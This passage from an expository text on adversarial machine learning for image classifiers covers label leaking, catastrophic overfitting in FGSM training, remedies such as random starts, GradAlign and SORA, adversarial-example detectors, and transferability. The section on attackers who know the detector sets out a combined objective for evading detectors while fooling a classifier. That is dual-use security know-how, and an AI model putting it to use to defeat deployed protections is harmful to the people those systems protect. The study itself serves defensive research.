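Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same picture without it. When they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class, which does not use the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean pictures and 73.4% at ε = 8, so the attack lowered accuracy again. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their results vary more. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples leaked labels too, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice beside the digits that FGSM still made it misclassify.

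An FGSM-trained network's accuracy on FGSM examples therefore partly measures how well it recognizes the pattern. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's predicted label instead of the true one, but this works badly in training. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on FGSM with predicted labels had 40.9% accuracy on ordinary FGSM examples at ε = 8, barely more than the 37.9% of a network without adversarial training. Training with single steps towards a random class or the least likely class gave 76.5% and 76.2%, respectively.

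### Iterative attacks after one-step training

Resistance to one single-step attack carried over to the others. Whichever one-step method Kurakin and colleagues trained on, accuracy improved against all the one-step methods they tested, but this did not extend to iterative attacks. The table compares ordinary training with training on single steps towards the least likely class, at ε = 8:

| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
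|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

One-step training brought accuracy on the attack it used close to clean accuracy, but an iterative attack with the same target and budget still reduced accuracy to 3.0%. Label leaking can't explain this failure, because the training examples did not depend on the true label. Larger networks, with twice as many filters in every layer, had the same problem. Their accuracy on one-step examples came close to clean accuracy, but their accuracy on iterative examples stayed well below it.

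Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but gained no robustness and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A year later Mądry and colleagues did gain robustness this way on CIFAR-10, though every update required computing several extra gradients.

### A sudden collapse

Training on a one-step attack often seems to work at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at ε = 8/255 and tracked its accuracy under FGSM and PGD. The two accuracies stayed close for about 22 epochs (passes through the training set). Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have seen a large improvement and missed the collapse under PGD.

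Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better than Free*. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training pictures and worse on new ones. Here, PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training pictures, because the network has overfitted to the attack used in training rather than to particular pictures.

Such a network learns a loss shaped like 4δ − 40δ², the one-coordinate example that illustrated overshooting. FGSM steps over the peak to a point where the loss is no higher than at the start, so training on that point corrects nothing, while an iterative attack still finds the peak. This shape lowers the training loss without removing the adversarial examples. It is a form of gradient masking, since the gradient at the original picture no longer points to where the network fails.

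### The dispute over random starts

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could succeed if each attack started from a random point in the box. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
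| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The best one-step version came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. Wong and colleagues also checked that the PGD test had not overstated this robustness. They used an exact method on two small MNIST networks to prove that no perturbation within 0.1 could change the classification of 96.8% of digits after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

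Wong and colleagues credited the variety of the training examples. Plain FGSM moves each coordinate by ε or, where the gradient is zero, not at all, so the training examples contain no changes of intermediate size. Starting from a random point adds them. With a step of 16/255 (2ε), every coordinate again ended at the limit, and the collapse returned. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to span the whole set of permitted perturbations.

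An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion contradicts that conclusion. They moved every PGD perturbation to a corner of the L-infinity box, so the network trained on no examples from inside it. Its robust accuracy still matched that of ordinary PGD training (50.64% against 50.48%), while FGSM training ended at zero. Corner examples are therefore good enough for training if several gradients are used to choose the corner.

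They proposed instead that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a single gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. If so, a shorter FGSM step without any randomness should work as well. With a fixed step of 7/255 from the original picture, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step, all with early stopping. This would also explain why the run with steps of 16/255 failed, since those steps produce perturbations of full length.

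However, a random start prevents the problem only at smaller budgets. With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, training worked for budgets up to 9/255 and collapsed completely at 10/255. At 16/255, stopping training before the collapse left 22.24% accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. Shortening the step also has a drawback, because the network then trains on a smaller box than an attacker may use.

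Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, gave a different account. They measured robustness every ten batches instead of the usual once per epoch. Even in a successful run with random starts, robustness dropped suddenly, then recovered within a few batches. In a failed run, it dropped in the same way but did not recover. They suggested that a random start sometimes lets FGSM find a harmful direction again after the gradient has become misleading, and that a few examples made this way are enough to restore robustness.

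To test this, they removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. Adding the random start back made collapses much rarer. With random starts but no PGD batches, all 25 runs, each with a different random seed, collapsed before the 70th of 100 planned epochs.

The two accounts are compatible, and neither requires the training examples to fill the box. Shorter perturbations can explain why collapses become rarer, and recovery can explain why a run survives a collapse.

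### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the best point in the box if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the original picture with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y) )

Each coordinate of η is a random number between −ε and +ε. The alignment is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 if they are perpendicular. In the collapsing CIFAR-10 run, it was 0.85 in the untrained network and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations began to point in different directions. A perpendicular gradient gives an attacker almost no information about the loss at the edge of the box, so the corners FGSM picked after the collapse were nearly useless.

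Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse at ε = 10/255 in a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. On an unaltered picture, its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it were mostly off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment between the gradients with and without noise from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

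The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255 and over runs of 200 epochs. Training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because the penalty requires differentiating through the gradient. The penalty is not always necessary, since plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

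### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to adapt the attack to the shape of the loss. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues set the step size for each picture according to how similar its starting noise is to the gradient. *SORA*, presented at a conference in July 2026, uses the slope at both ends of the step instead. For a step in the direction p of the gradient's signs, let r be the slope at the end divided by the slope at the start:

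r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

Here g is the gradient at the start and g′ the gradient at the end. If the slope falls steadily, a trial step of length α₀ reaches the peak when extended to

α = α₀ / (1 − r)

In the one-coordinate example, a trial step of 0.02 lowers the slope from 4 to 2.4. That makes r = 0.6 and α = 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, a step that lands exactly on the peak. If the loss is a straight line, r is 1 and the method takes its longest permitted step, 2ε.

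The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs a backward pass on the adversarial example to update the weights. *SORA* averages r over earlier batches to set a maximum step size for the next batch, then draws a separate step size between zero and that maximum for each coordinate. It clips the result only to the valid pixel range, so some training examples lie outside the L-infinity box.

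The cosine similarity between the same two gradients, called PertAlign, gives an early warning. In an FGSM training run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch but takes extra computation to measure.

The benefit depends on the dataset. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 variant under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise without clipping it to the box, and AAER penalises adversarial examples that have a lower loss than the original image.

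| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| *SORA* | 35.54% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the older remedies failed almost completely. On ImageNet-100, a reduced version of ImageNet, *SORA* led by just over a point. On CIFAR-10 it almost always selected the longest step, which suggests that the loss was already linear enough.

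*SORA*'s ablation on PathMNIST gives little support to its claim that varied perturbations explain part of its success, a variant of the explanation by Wong and colleagues. Removing the separate random step for each coordinate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%. As in the earlier experiments, choosing a suitable perturbation length mattered far more than randomness.

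### Testing detectors on unseen attacks

A detector is a second classifier that labels each image "clean" or "adversarial". Some detectors use only the image, and others also use the activations inside the network they protect. Most learn from examples of known attacks, so a careful test includes attacks they were not trained on.

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced each picture to 51 numbers. Most describe its brightness gradients, and the rest cover frequencies, edges, texture and distance from a set of normal pictures. They trained small classifiers to detect adversarial pictures from these numbers, using one of four sources for training: FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, or DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was about 98% to nearly 100% when the classifiers were tested on the same source, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they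 were tested on the others. The lowest figure came from training on Carlini and Wagner's attack and testing on DAmageNet.

Boosted decision trees, which can fit complicated rules, did better than a support vector machine (SVM) when the training and test attacks matched, but the SVM did better when they differed, averaging 96.9% compared with 95.2%. This is probably because the trees learned more details peculiar to the training attack. Yang and colleagues still call the trees the best overall, because their average for ranking the pictures was slightly higher.

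*NeuroTrace* (2026) tests whether a detector trained on gradient attacks can also detect the Square attack. It records which units in a CIFAR-10 network are active for a picture and how they feed into each other, then uses a second neural network to classify this graph as clean or adversarial. After training on white-box attacks, the detector had an accuracy of 98.33% on a mixture of clean pictures and Square examples. After training on attacks without gradient access, its accuracy was 100% on FGSM and 96.67% on PGD.

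These percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 60 pictures, half of them clean. If so, the detector caught all 30 adversarial examples made with Square and raised one false alarm. With so few pictures, a true accuracy of about 91% could produce the same result. The finding is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the detector works equally well on both kinds of attack.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare than in a balanced test. In a larger test, with the detector trained and tested on the same attack, *NeuroTrace* detected 90.5% of PGD examples and 98.0% of Square examples at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures. If one picture in a thousand were adversarial, this threshold would produce about ten false alarms for every real attack. Recording a graph also took 16 to 21 seconds per picture, so the method currently suits later investigation better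 than live filtering.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested another detector on Square and 12 other kinds of alteration. It compares the network's usual internal description of a picture with a second version, made by rounding every pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, up or down according to a secret key. A value of 0.38, for example, becomes 0.37 or 0.41. An adversarial perturbation should move the picture towards another class in the first version without a matching move in the second. In the test with Square examples, the detector was 97.6% accurate, compared with 88.5% for feature squeezing, a much simpler method that checks whether the prediction changes when software reduces the picture's colour depth or smooths it. Kaul and Babar's detector did worst on blurred pictures, at 85.7%, because blurring distorts both versions in similar ways.

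*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on PGD achieves strong results on unseen attacks, including AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's method. Together, the tests on unseen attacks make it unlikely that detectors learn only one algorithm's pattern. FGSM and Square perturbations look very different, but both make the network's internal activity unusual enough for another model to detect.

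### Attackers who know the detector

An attack that is new to a detector is not necessarily designed to evade it. FGSM, PGD and Square are designed only to change the classifier's label. An attacker who knows about the detector must find an image within the L-infinity bound that the classifier gets wrong and the detector labels clean. Good results against FGSM, PGD and Square are weak evidence that a detector would catch such an image, because the images those attacks produce were not chosen to evade it.

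A detector that catches FGSM images can miss other adversarial images within the same bound. On the four-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 1, −3), FGSM at ε = 0.15 turns the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2) into (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.35). This lowers the score for "cat" from 0.7 to −0.35 and changes the label to "dog". Suppose a detector adds the first and third pixels, subtracts the other two, and flags any result below 0.1. The original gives 0.5 and the FGSM image gives −0.1, so the detector catches the FGSM image, along with any PGD example that ends at the same corner. But the attacker needs only a negative score. Changing just the first and last pixels, which have the largest weights, gives (0.45, 0.4, 0.5, 0.35). The classifier's score is then −0.05, so the label is still "dog", but the detector's result is 0.2, so it doesn't flag the image.

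With real networks, the attacker can search for such an image by gradient ascent on a combined objective:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ)

Here D is the detector's loss for the answer "clean", and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods with objectives designed for each. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is, in principle, nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

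Kaul and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who knew everything about it except the secret key. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets, compared with about 97% to 98% for most ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. The detector still worked, but part of the protection depends on the key staying secret. The word "provable" in the paper's title does not mean that evasion is ruled out, because the central theorem guarantees a difference between the two versions of a picture only if the neighbours of the adversarial image are spread out widely enough in the network's description. An attacker can look for images that don't meet this condition.

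Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used only attacks with a combined objective in the final tests of *GraphRectify*. They trained detectors on PGD examples at 8/255 and measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over all tests, ROC-AUC was 0.877 and accuracy at a fixed threshold was 70.8%. These figures are well below the near-perfect scores in tests where the attacker ignores the detector, although those tests also used different networks and detectors.

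Even 0.877 may be too favourable to the detector. The average was 0.836 for a single FGSM step and 0.912 for a 100-step attack modelled on Auto-PGD, so the attack with more computation was easier to detect, probably because the weight was fixed at λ = 1. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the label has changed, so an iterative attack can keep increasing the classifier's loss instead of evading the detector. An attacker could switch to evading the detector as soon as the label is wrong, or try several values of λ.

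The same study also tested replacing the protected network. *GraphRectify* adapts a detector to a new network by learning small corrections to that network's internal features, and the average of 0.877 is for detectors adapted this way. Without adaptation, ROC-AUC was 0.299, so the detector usually scored clean pictures higher than adversarial ones. A detector that reads internal activations may therefore generalise to new attacks but still fail on a new network.

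### Which examples fool other models

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues compared how well examples from different attacks transfer between four similar ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random weights, a third Inception v3 with a different type of unit, and an Inception v4. They made examples on each network at ε = 16 and tested them on the other three.

They measured transfer in two ways. The first counts only examples that fooled the source network on pictures it had classified correctly before. The second counts all the altered pictures, including those on which the attack had failed:

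| Attack | Fooled another network, successful examples only | Error rate of another network, all examples |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47% to 59% | 45% to 55% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 30% to 46% | 40% to 51% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 9% to 15% | 27% to 35% |

By the first measure, the attack that was best at fooling its source network was the worst at fooling others. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network by exploiting details of its weights that other networks do not share. A larger ε increased the transfer rate for every attack.

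The gap between FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack is much smaller on the second measure. Part of the difference in the first column comes from the choice of pictures. FGSM fools the source network less often, so more of its successes are easy pictures, which other networks also tend to get wrong. A real gap remains when an error means that the true class is missing from a network's top five. FGSM examples caused such errors on 22% to 30% of all pictures, and untargeted iterative examples on 13% to 19%. The attack towards the least likely class transferred worst by every measure.

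Later researchers kept the repeated steps and tried to reduce the overfitting. The momentum iterative method of 2017 makes the perturbation depend less on any single gradient. In 2023, the structure invariant attack randomly transformed separate blocks in copies of the picture and computed gradients on those copies. Another method that year looked for broad, flat regions of high loss instead of narrow peaks. A perturbation that still works after such changes is more likely to work on a different network. The 2016 result therefore applies to plain iterative attacks and does not show that single steps have a general advantage.

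It is less clear how well Square examples transfer. Many of them lie just past the target's decision boundary, and another network with a slightly different boundary may still classify them correctly. But the attack's starting stripes do not depend on the target. At ε = 0.05, these stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures, so some of those images would probably fool other convolutional networks too. At 4/255, where the attack needs many more queries, fewer examples should transfer. Attackers who can run Square already have access to the target's scores, so they have little need for transfer.
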